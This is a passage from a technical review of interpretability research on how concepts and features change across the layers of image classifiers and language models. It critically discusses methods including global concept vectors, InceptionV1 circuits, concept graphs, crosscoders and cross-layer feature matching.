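1. A small network for each layer compresses its CAVs to a common length, and a matching decoder learns to restore them.
2. Contrastive learning aligns the compressed vectors. It pulls the vectors for one concept at different layers together and pushes them away from vectors trained on random images.
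3. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer, merges the aligned vectors into one. The decoders turn this global vector back into a vector for each layer, and the researchers compute TCAV scores from those.

The method makes the scores vary less from layer to layer. For "striped" and the class "zebra", the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.185 to 0.042 in GoogLeNet, from 0.145 to 0.017 in MobileNetV2 and from 0.073 to 0.050 in ResNet50V2.

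But the third step explicitly trains the merged vector to minimize the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. A second penalty keeps the decoded vectors close to the aligned ones, and by default it has a third of the weight. Low variance is therefore what the method should produce whether or not the network has a consistent concept. Results that He and colleagues report for variants of the method in GoogLeNet support this objection:

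| Version | Average score for "striped" | Standard deviation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| Full method | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Without alignment | 0.844 | 0.134 |
| Without merging | 0.672 | 0.220 |
| Equal weight on both penalties | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| Three times the weight on staying close | 0.820 | 0.192 |

With alignment but no merging, the scores varied more from layer to layer than they did with ordinary TCAV. Putting more weight on staying close to the aligned vectors brought back nearly all of the original variation. When He and colleagues removed all penalties for changing the vectors, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, which made them consistent but meaningless.

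Their best evidence against the objection comes from maps showing where each concept appears in a picture, because the training didn't use location. For "striped", the maps from the global vector concentrated on the zebra's body, while those from ordinary CAVs also highlighted parts of the sky. This suggests that merging removes some distractors, but it is based on looking at a few examples. They also altered the "dotted" images to make "dotted" seem important for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. The ordinary score there rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. However, a vector that draws on many layers should resist an attack on one of them even if those layers represent different things.

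Steady scores aren't necessarily more accurate either. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scored slightly higher for zebras than "striped" did, at 0.628 against 0.600. And if stripes influence the zebra class mainly in earlier layers, as Kim and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, forcing the scores to agree hides a real difference between layers. The global vector may be useful to someone who needs one summary score per concept. One could test whether it also describes the network by adding its decoded version at an early layer and checking whether activity at a later layer shifts in the direction decoded for that layer. He and colleagues leave causal analysis of how concepts pass between layers to future work.

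### The same gap in brain decoding

Karami and colleagues trained separate decoders for orientation from V1 to IT, which also left the rule for converting one stage's format into the next unknown. But their gratings differed in little besides tilt, whereas photographs of striped things differ from random photographs in many ways besides the stripes.

The rule for how concepts change from layer to layer is easier to find in a network than in the ventral visual stream, because a researcher can change the activity at one layer of a network and compute exactly what happens at the next. The rule can be simple. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) examined a transformer in which the directions of all the concepts turned together by about 29 degrees per layer, and a single rotation for each step accounted for most of the change.

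## Parts assembled into objects: curves, cars and concept graphs in image classifiers

A rotation can carry a concept from one layer to the next but can't produce a new one. To explain where a concept such as "car" comes from, a researcher has to find which earlier features a layer combines and how. The clearest examples come from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined one unit and one weight at a time in *Zoom In* (2020). They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit".

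### How to read a curve detector's weights

Layer mixed3b, early in the network, contains a family of units that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers curves at one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. They don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

For each unit, the weights from one earlier channel form a small grid, here five by five. If $x_c(p)$ is the activity of channel $c$ at position $p$, the later unit's activity is

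$$y(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_c \sum_\delta w_c(\delta)\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the 25 positions in the grid, and $b$ is a constant. A positive weight at the top left of channel $c$'s grid means that the later unit responds more when $c$ is active above and to the left of that unit's position.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. In the grid of weights from a simple curve detector to a full one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small or negative weights. The full detector therefore responds to pieces of curve that line up along a longer curve. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at every point. When the full detector's orientation changes, the pattern of weights rotates by the same angle.

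Olah and colleagues tested this rule directly by setting all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. The handmade units behaved much like the originals.

The rule is incomplete, though. The weights they display combine two successive steps and leave out the ReLU between them, and they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They also accept that some rare stimulus other than a curve might activate the units.

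### Curves and corners in V4

The macaque cortex also has neurons that prefer curves. In *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* (2021), Jiang, Andolina and colleagues used a microscope to measure calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, in two awake monkeys. They first scanned a few millimeters of V4 for patches that preferred curves or corners, then recorded 535 neurons in and around those patches. Neurons with similar preferences clustered, mostly within about 300 micrometers of each other.

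About 65% of the neurons significantly preferred curves and corners to single bars, while 1.5% preferred bars. These figures don't describe V4 in general, because the researchers chose patches that responded to curves and corners.

The cortical neurons that strongly preferred curves responded weakly to three connected straight segments that roughly followed the same arc. A neuron that only added up edges along an arc should respond at least partly to this shape, because some of its edges are in about the right place. Inhibition from corners, or a high threshold, could explain the weak response. The negative weights in InceptionV1 have a similar effect.

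But the similarity is only in what the units respond to. Jiang and colleagues didn't trace the neurons' inputs. They suggest that a preference for corners might emerge from some V2 neurons' preference for combinations of orientations, and that nearby neurons or feedback could also contribute. They averaged each response from 0.5 to 1.25 seconds after the shape appeared, which left plenty of time for IT to send signals back, so their recordings can't distinguish these possibilities.

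The general route from V1 through V2 to V4 is well established. However, these recordings do not show which V2 neurons send input to a particular curve neuron, or with what weights, which is the information that would correspond to InceptionV1's grids.

### Dog heads and cars

In InceptionV1, a circuit for dog heads extends over four layers. It has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right, which inhibit each other over three layers. The circuit then combines them in units that respond to both directions. The position of parts also matters. For example, a unit for a head with a neck responds to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck.

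This resembles the wiring that Freiwald and Tsao proposed for the face patches, where cells that respond to single views feed cells that respond to several. Freiwald and Tsao had to guess the connections, but in the image classifier we can read them from the weights.

A unit in a later layer, mixed4c, detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. The invented weights below show why the positions matter.

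| Row of the grid | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the constant $b$ is −1. An ordinary car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the unit's activity is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Windows alone give 1 − 1 = 0. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. By the same rule, the unit would stop responding to the ordinary car if all the wheel weights were zero.

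These circuits are strong evidence that composition happens, but weaker evidence about how common it is, since they are a few examples from one network, picked partly because they were easy to understand.

### Cars among the dog detectors

Olah and colleagues expected another car detector in the layer after mixed4c, but the strongest connections from mixed4c's car unit went to several units that mainly seemed to detect dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

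For an invented example, take three units that each detect one breed of dog. A pug raises the first unit by 2, a collie the second and a poodle the third, while a car raises all three by 1. Two units in the next layer could then compute

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 - 2), \qquad \text{pug} = \text{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$$

A car gives a car reading of 1 and a pug reading of 0. A pug gives a car reading of 0 and a pug reading of 2. Similar formulas recover the other two breeds, so three units represent four features. The method fails when a pug sits in front of a car, because the activity is then (3, 1, 1) and the car reading is 3 rather than 1. This failure does the network little harm if dogs and cars rarely appear together.

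A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called "polysemantic". Such units don't prove that a layer uses superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation can also produce them. In the two-unit example with stripes and brightness, each unit of the second layer responded to both features, although the features had perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term "superposition" only when the features' directions overlap and one decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

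In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata withdrew the interpretation he had helped develop. He writes that no later unit reads the combination of dog units that supposedly stores the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. On his account, the three units in the example exist, but no unit computes the car reading. Shi and colleagues' definition wouldn't settle this dispute, because it depends on whether a decoder could recover the car, not on whether the network does.

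According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an account of the essay by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, the "dog" units respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. Pictures synthesized to activate them had shown dogs because the training set contains far more dogs than cars. The car signal continues from these units into later circuits for both cars and dogs. This is compatible with the claim that nothing reads the combination, because later units may use the information that something faces the camera without reconstructing "car" from the pattern across units.

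The car concept can't have been lost entirely at this layer, because the network goes on to distinguish several kinds of car. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so any information about cars in its last layers has to pass through this one. The disagreement is about the form in which that information survives. The 2020 reading is that the car feature persists in a new format, while the 2026 reading is that the network has already used it to build something else.

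One could test this with front and side views of cars that activate the mixed4c car detector equally. If the next layer stores a copy of "car", both views should produce much the same pattern in the dog units. If those units detect objects that face the camera, the front views should activate them more, and so should a symmetrical object that is neither a dog nor a car.

The interpretation of the network's most famous polysemantic unit has undergone a similar reversal. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that the unit responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denied that these shared some subtle feature. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape. 雷峰网 adds that foxes' faces and flames activate it, while round shapes suppress it.

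The new reading makes sharper predictions, but this unit shows that a confident interpretation can be wrong. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

### Dictionaries or neurons

If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the features before looking for circuits, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent in single neurons. This suggests that looking only at neurons had given researchers an incomplete picture of even the network's best-understood family of features.

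Cammarata draws the opposite lesson from retraining the network. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In another experiment described by 雷峰网, he cut mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The ten units became less specific but didn't mix unrelated things. One of them covered curves and rings that ten separate detectors had handled before.

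This is good evidence that a network short of units doesn't always use superposition. It doesn't show what the original network did with 480 units, because the two networks could have learned different solutions. If a single unit responds to curves at all ten orientations, a later layer can no longer detect a circle by adding up curves at known orientations.

Most of the other new evidence for neurons comes from language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and makes the word "John" more likely for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their outputs kept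 roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to most other layers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized parts of one large language model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used them to trace causal circuits.

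However, a sparse circuit can still contain many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. As the Gemma 3 models grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A researcher might understand every neuron in a large model's circuit and still have too many to summarize in a short rule.

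These results make it less likely that every layer is a knot that someone must untangle first. They don't show what happened to the car in InceptionV1, since transformers carry features forward in a residual stream that InceptionV1 lacks. (A transformer can also spread one feature over neurons in several layers, a possibility known as cross-layer superposition.)

### Building a graph of concepts

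Reading circuits by hand is slow. Olah and colleagues mention thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, automated the search for concepts and for the links between them. Their method takes 50 pictures of one class, such as tow trucks, and requires no concept labels:

1. Divide each picture into regions by clustering the network's activity at different positions, starting at the deepest selected layer. Then split each region further with the activity of the layer before it, and continue down to the earliest layer.
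2. Cut out each region, blank out its surroundings, enlarge it and pass it through the network again. Average the resulting activity over positions and cluster the regions from all 50 pictures. Each cluster is a concept, and its center represents it.
3. For every pair of concepts at two layers, train a concept activation vector for the earlier one. Then test whether moving the earlier layer's activity along that vector brings the later layer's activity closer to the center of the later concept.

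Let $a(x)$ be the earlier layer's activity for region $x$, $f$ the part of the network between the two layers, $q$ the later concept's center and $v$ the earlier concept's vector. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\nabla_a \lVert f(a(x)) - q\rVert \cdot v$$

As in TCAV, the link's weight is the share of positive sensitivities, in this case the fraction of the later concept's regions where the sensitivity is positive. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign it needs for a positive score to mean a move toward the center, as the paper describes.) The graph omits links whose scores don't differ reliably from those for random pictures.

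In VGG-16's concept graph for tow trucks, wheels and asphalt at the eighth convolutional layer link to "wheel on the road" at the ninth. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and a graph of every layer takes about 36 hours.

### How well the graphs hold up

Kowal and colleagues first checked that the regions grow with depth, as receptive fields do. The table gives the average region size as a percentage of the picture. The baseline is an older method that divides pictures by color, without using the network.

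| Selected layer | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-b (a transformer) | Baseline, tested on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 35.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 2.1 |

This is a weak test because the method splits each layer's regions out of those from the layer above, so earlier regions have to be smaller whatever the network does. In the transformer, the regions still grow fivefold even though units can use the whole picture from the first layer, which supports the suspicion that the growth comes from the method.

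In the second, more informative check, the researchers picked one concept at random at each of four layers for 50 ImageNet classes and subtracted its direction from the activity. In every model tested, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. The network's decision therefore depends more on these concepts than on random directions of the same strength.

For the third check, on the links, Kowal and colleagues averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and compared the result with the network's total class score for the concept's regions. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16 and ViT-b, but depth might explain some of the correlation. Regions from later layers show more of the object and so should get higher class scores, and in the four-layer graphs the later links are also stronger. The total score also grows with the number of regions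 in a concept. Comparing average scores for concepts at the same layer would remove both problems.

### Branching in convolutional networks and transformers

The branching factor is roughly the number of concepts at one layer that link to the same concept at another. In four-layer graphs, it fell steadily with depth in convolutional networks but stayed about the same in transformers until the last layer. All the networks ended with about two concepts per class, typically the object and its background. The strength of the links into the final decision varied more in transformers, which Kowal and colleagues interpret as a sign that transformers are better at distinguishing important concepts from unimportant ones.

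The graphs of every layer, which cover ten classes in three networks, have some patterns in common. The number of concepts peaked at about 20, about 30% to 40% of the way through each network. The branching factor ranged from 5 to 15 before dropping to about two.

But the strength of the links depends on which layers the graph includes, as well as on the network. Later links were stronger than early ones when the graph included four selected layers, but VGG-16's average weights fell in the later layers when every layer was included.

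The researchers also used graphs to examine why a ResNet-50 had classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. They compared each region of the picture with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closest to tricycle concepts, but the background and a collapsible hood were closest to rickshaw concepts from the second selected layer onward.

This diagnosis is plausible, and Kowal and colleagues sensibly say only that these regions may have caused the error. A simple test would be to paint out the hood and run the picture through the network again.

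### Whether a link shows that one concept built another

A link in such a graph is a claim about what would happen if the earlier activity changed slightly, so it is better evidence than a correlation between layers. It is much weaker evidence than the weights in a circuit that researchers have read by hand.

One weakness of measuring the distance to a center is that it can hide a link between concepts. Suppose the later layer has a single unit that adds wheel and asphalt. Four regions that show a wheel on the road produce totals of 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the center is 4. Slightly increasing the wheel input moves the first two regions toward the center and the last two away from it. The link therefore gets a weight of 0.5, the same as a random direction would get, even though the unit adds wheel in all four cases.

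Real layers are nonlinear, so their weights won't necessarily be near 0.5, but a weak link still doesn't prove a weak contribution. Kowal and colleagues chose the distance because it matches their clustering method and reduces noise. Measuring whether the activity moves along the later concept's own direction would avoid the problem but bring back some of that noise.

The links also don't specify how the parts combine. InceptionV1's car detector requires windows and wheels together, while its final dog-head units respond to a head facing either left or right, but a graph could show two positive links in both cases. Each link also relies on concept activation vectors, which can pick up things that occur alongside the concept. The vector for wheels, for example, may partly represent the asphalt that nearly always appears with them.

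Interventions can address these problems if they measure the later concept. The suppression test measured only the network's accuracy, so a concept could have affected the classification through a path other than the link in the graph. A researcher could suppress wheels at VGG-16's eighth layer and check whether "wheel on the road" weakens at the ninth while a concept not linked to wheels stays the same. Suppressing asphalt alone, and then wheels and asphalt together, would show whether the later concept depends on having both or just adds their contributions.

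Newer methods test whole circuits instead. Kim, Kim and colleagues extracted about 6,600 features from all layers of vision transformers and replaced the transformers' computations with connections between these features. The resulting circuits were much simpler but still faithful to the original model, and showed, among other things, how the transformers encode curves. Attribution graphs also connect learned features across layers, one input at a time. The concept graphs haven't been tested as replacements for the network. Even a circuit that can replace the network can contain a wrong link if another path makes up for the error, so the individual links need to be tested with interventions as well.

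## Sparse features followed through the layers of language models

Comparing directions couldn't show what happened to InceptionV1's car detector, because its layer and the next have different channels. Transformers don't have this problem, because all their layers share the coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers have mostly used this advantage to study language models, so the most direct measurements of drift across depth come from those models.

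Researchers match features across layers mainly by two of the tests of sameness, direction and activation profile. Each test can detect a kind of drift that the other can't.

### Keeping the direction fixed

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated features in different layers as the same if they had the same direction. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, an early language model, and then measured how strongly each direction was active at each layer.

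One direction responded to the word "left". At layer 0, it was equally active for every sense of the word. At layer 2, it was more active when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the house", and by layer 4 it responded almost only to that sense. A simple classifier that used only the direction's value at layer 4 to detect when "left" was a verb had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%.

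Another direction responded to numbers and parentheses in general at layers 4 and 6, and to conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" at layer 8. In both cases the direction was the same across layers by design, and its meaning became narrower with depth.

The strengths of the directions also changed smoothly from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues took this as a sign that early features fade gradually instead of vanishing, although some smoothness is inevitable when neighboring layers contain nearly the same sum. Their method couldn't detect a feature whose direction changed between layers, because the dictionary would need a separate entry for each new direction and nothing would link the entries.

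### Keeping the activation profile fixed

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used the opposite rule. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Each feature has a single value for each token, and this value applies to all the layers, but the feature can have a different direction in each one. If $h_\ell$ is the activity at layer $\ell$, the encoder adds up evidence from all layers, and the decoder rebuilds each layer separately:

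$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell h_\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b_d^\ell + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^\ell$$

Here $d_i^\ell$ is the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell\rVert$$

For each feature, the second term adds a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the feature's value times the total length of its directions. If a feature has the value 2 and its directions at three layers have lengths 1, 0.5 and 0, the penalty is $\lambda \times 2 \times 1.5 = 3\lambda$. A feature therefore has a long direction at a layer only if it helps to rebuild that layer's activity.

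In the earlier two-unit example, the stripe feature lay along (1, 0) in one layer and (0.6, 0.8) in the next. A crosscoder can represent this as one feature with a direction in each layer. Its encoder could take half of the stripe value from each layer, with weights (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), or all of it from the first layer, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both encoders give the same feature values, so the crosscoder reconstructs both layers perfectly in either case.

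A crosscoder can't represent a feature whose meaning changes from layer to layer, because each crosscoder feature has the same activation profile at every layer by design. The "left" direction in BERT would probably become several crosscoder features, one for the word in any sense and another for the verb.

Crosscoders are attractive mainly because they represent a persistent feature once instead of once per layer. Suppose two features are present at five consecutive layers, and a third, computed from them, is present at the last three. Training a separate dictionary for each layer would give 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would have three.

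### Drift in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate sparse autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers share a lot of structure. But at large training budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

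Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it. Some faded suddenly, but many faded gradually and still had fairly long vectors at most or all of the layers. The directions of most features were much more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even at layers where the feature remained strong. The amount of drift varied a lot between features. One kept nearly the same direction for as long as it was present, while another persisted through the whole model and changed direction rapidly.

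A feature that builds up over several layers may be in cross-layer superposition, meaning that those layers represent it jointly. This is plausible in a transformer because neighboring MLPs read almost the same sum and can work nearly in parallel. Layer 5 might compute half of a feature and layer 6 the other half. But the feature would also grow gradually if layer 5 computed all of it and layer 6 amplified the result. A researcher could test this by deleting layer 5's contribution and checking whether layer 6's contribution shrinks, as it should if layer 6 only amplifies the feature.

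Cross-layer superposition also makes it harder to determine how many features a network can represent. Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features spread over several layers, since existing limits apply to a single layer of a given width.

### What an MLP does to a feature

To see where the drift comes from, Lindsey and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Its encoder read only from the residual stream, but its decoder had to rebuild both. They then compared the lengths of each feature's two directions and found three clearly separate groups:

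- Some features had a long direction only in the residual stream, so the MLP did not write them again.
- Others had a long direction only in the MLP's output, so the MLP had computed them.
- The rest appeared in both places.

The newly computed features are evidence of composition. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features that each responded to one such word in particular contexts. The researchers could read these connections from the crosscoder, in which an input feature with value $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ contributes $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_k)$ to a new feature with encoder weights $e_k$.

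The directions of features found both before and after the MLP tended to be similar, but only weakly, and the degree of similarity varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features drift because MLPs relay many of them along a different direction without otherwise changing them. For example, if a feature lies along (1, 0) in the residual stream and the MLP adds 0.8 times the feature's value along (0, 1), the sum lies along (1, 0.8). The feature has turned by 39 degrees, but its activation profile is the same.

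In ResNet50, by contrast, Fel and colleagues found that the residual branch alone carried nearly all the information about simple features. The language model's MLPs seem to write many features again even though the residual stream would have carried them anyway.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, but this experiment is the best evidence that the network itself changes features' directions, because it does not require matching features between separate dictionaries.

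### Features that depend on only two layers

Barez and colleagues describe crosscoders as a way to tell which features persist unchanged and which are modified by later computation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether most crosscoder features span several layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small language models and calculated two scores for each feature.

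Norm coherence uses the lengths $N_\ell$ of the feature's decoder directions. Functional coherence uses $S_\ell$, the average relative change in the feature's value when the researchers set layer $\ell$'s activity to zero at the crosscoder's input:

$$c^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_\ell N_\ell}{\max_\ell N_\ell}, \qquad c^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

With eight layers, both scores range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. In this invented example, the feature's normal value is 10:

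| Layer | Length of direction | Value with this layer set to zero | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

The lengths add up to 7.1, and the longest is 1, so the norm coherence is 7.1. The relative changes add up to 1.8, and the largest is 0.9, so the functional coherence is only 2. The standard crosscoders had similar scores. In Pythia-410M, a model with 24 layers, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2.

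Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. That seems too strong, because the two scores measure different parts of the crosscoder. Norm coherence describes where the decoder writes a feature, and functional coherence describes where the encoder reads it. The stripe feature has the same directions and values with either of its encoders, but its functional coherence is 2 when the encoder reads from both layers and 1 when it reads from one. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, reading it from a single layer is enough. Decoding the feature's value from each layer separately would be a better test.

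The study isn't a direct retest of the 2024 work either, because its crosscoders limit the number of active features to an average of 64 per token and don't penalize the length of the directions. A feature can therefore have a long direction at every layer without any added penalty, which may be why norm coherence is so high. In the 18-layer model, which had the penalty, most features had a clear peak.

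### Two changes to the crosscoder

Demou and colleagues propose two changes. In a standard crosscoder, the weights for different layers are independent. In theirs, the weights for all layers come from a common set of components. In the simpler of two versions they tested, the direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_i^\ell = \sum_r U_{ir} V_{\ell r}\, w_r$$

All features and layers share the vectors $w_r$, while $U_{ir}$ sets how much feature $i$ uses each vector and $V_{\ell r}$ sets how strongly each vector appears at layer $\ell$. The second change is layer masking, which gives each layer's activity a 5% chance of being set to zero for any given token during training. The crosscoder still has to rebuild all eight layers.

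Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence, though neither had this effect alone. Compared with the standard crosscoder, they reduced the reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. The researchers also tested how well the single best feature could classify texts, for example by topic or programming language. The table gives the average F1 score over six tasks, in percent, with the more flexible of the two versions:

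| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Common components | Common components and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Using common components improved the scores in all four models. Masking, the step that made features draw on more layers, lowered them by five to nine points. So the features that classified texts best were not the ones with the highest functional coherence.

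The increase in coherence is also less informative than it seems, because masking directly trains for features that persist when a layer is missing. The global concept vectors of He and colleagues had a similar weakness.

The content of the features is better evidence for the new method. A language model judged 3,319 of the new method's features in Gemma 2 2B to have a coherent meaning, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. High-coherence features included one for US states and cities and one for supernatural beings, while low-coherence features included ones for digits and closing brackets. But each result comes from a single training run, and the judge doesn't always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role.

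### Matching dictionaries after training

The alternative to a crosscoder is to train a separate dictionary on each layer and pair up the features afterwards. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for Gemma 2 without using any text. They compared the decoder directions of two dictionaries and looked for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimizes the total squared distance:

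$$\min_\pi \sum_i \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\rVert^2$$

This is a linear assignment problem. Activity in the residual stream grows with depth, so the researchers first multiplied each direction by the threshold at which its feature becomes active, to put the two layers on a comparable scale. They then used a language model to compare written descriptions of the paired features. For features starting in layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but was still considerable about five layers later.

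Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer of the network by translating its features into those of the next layer. From layer 10 onward, this had little effect on the model's predictions. But reusing the reconstructed activity from the previous layer worked at least as well, so the test may have succeeded more because of the residual stream than because the features were paired correctly.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) matched features from two layers by comparing the tokens that most activate them. They weighted each token by the feature's activation on it, and described all the tokens by their activity at one of the two layers. They measured the distance between two features with optimal transport, which finds the least total movement needed to turn one set of weighted tokens into the other.

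Suppose one feature is equally active on two tokens at positions 0 and 4 along a line, and another on two tokens at positions 1 and 5. Moving each half of the first feature's weight by one unit matches it to the second, so the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The features share no tokens, but they count as close because their tokens are similar.

Cao and colleagues tested this method and several others on 100 features for each pair of layers. The table gives the percentage of matches in which a language model judged the two features similar, based on a separate description of each. The chained methods match features from each layer to the next until they reach the target layer.

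| Matching rule | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | GPT-2, 5 and 11 | GPT-2, 0 and 11 | Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | Gemma, 12 and 25 | Gemma, 0 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 68.2 | 23.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Cosine between directions | 66.2 | 20.0 | 12.4 | 20.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Distance between directions | 55.6 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Cosine, chained | – | 7.8 | 5.4 | – | 9.4 | 4.4 |
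| Distance, chained | – | 6.8 | 6.0 | – | 11.2 | 5.2 |

Optimal transport did best in every column, but with 100 features a difference of a few points means little. The researchers also replaced features with their matches and measured how well the language model still predicted text, but this hardly distinguished the methods. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the prediction error was 3.775 with optimal transport and 3.785 with a method whose matches were right only 8.6% of the time.

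### Training dictionaries to correspond

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained the dictionaries to correspond from the start. Working backward from the last layer, they trained each layer's active features to predict the active features of the layer above. They then measured how strongly each feature's direction drives every feature in the layer above, and what share of the total comes from the five strongest connections. In GPT-2 Large, this share averaged 23% for ordinary autoencoders, 37% for crosscoders and 55% for the new method.

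These numbers are not accuracies, because a feature can have a few strong connections to features with a different meaning. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also overlaps with what the method trains for. Extra training without the sparse target gave much weaker correspondence, so the gain doesn't come from longer training alone. The features also worked better for changing the model's output, which the training didn't directly reward. When the researchers adjusted all methods to alter the output by the same amount, their own method had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 comparisons.

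They followed 20 chains of features through GPT-2 Large. One feature, for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Other chains merged, and one feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Because the training favored features that had successors, the loss of one is better evidence of a change in the network than a failed match between dictionaries trained independently.

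### Three sources of apparent drift

A feature may lack a good match at the next layer because the network rewrote it, because the two dictionaries divided the same information differently, or because the matching rule paired it with the wrong feature. All three lower the accuracies in the table, but experiments can partly distinguish them.

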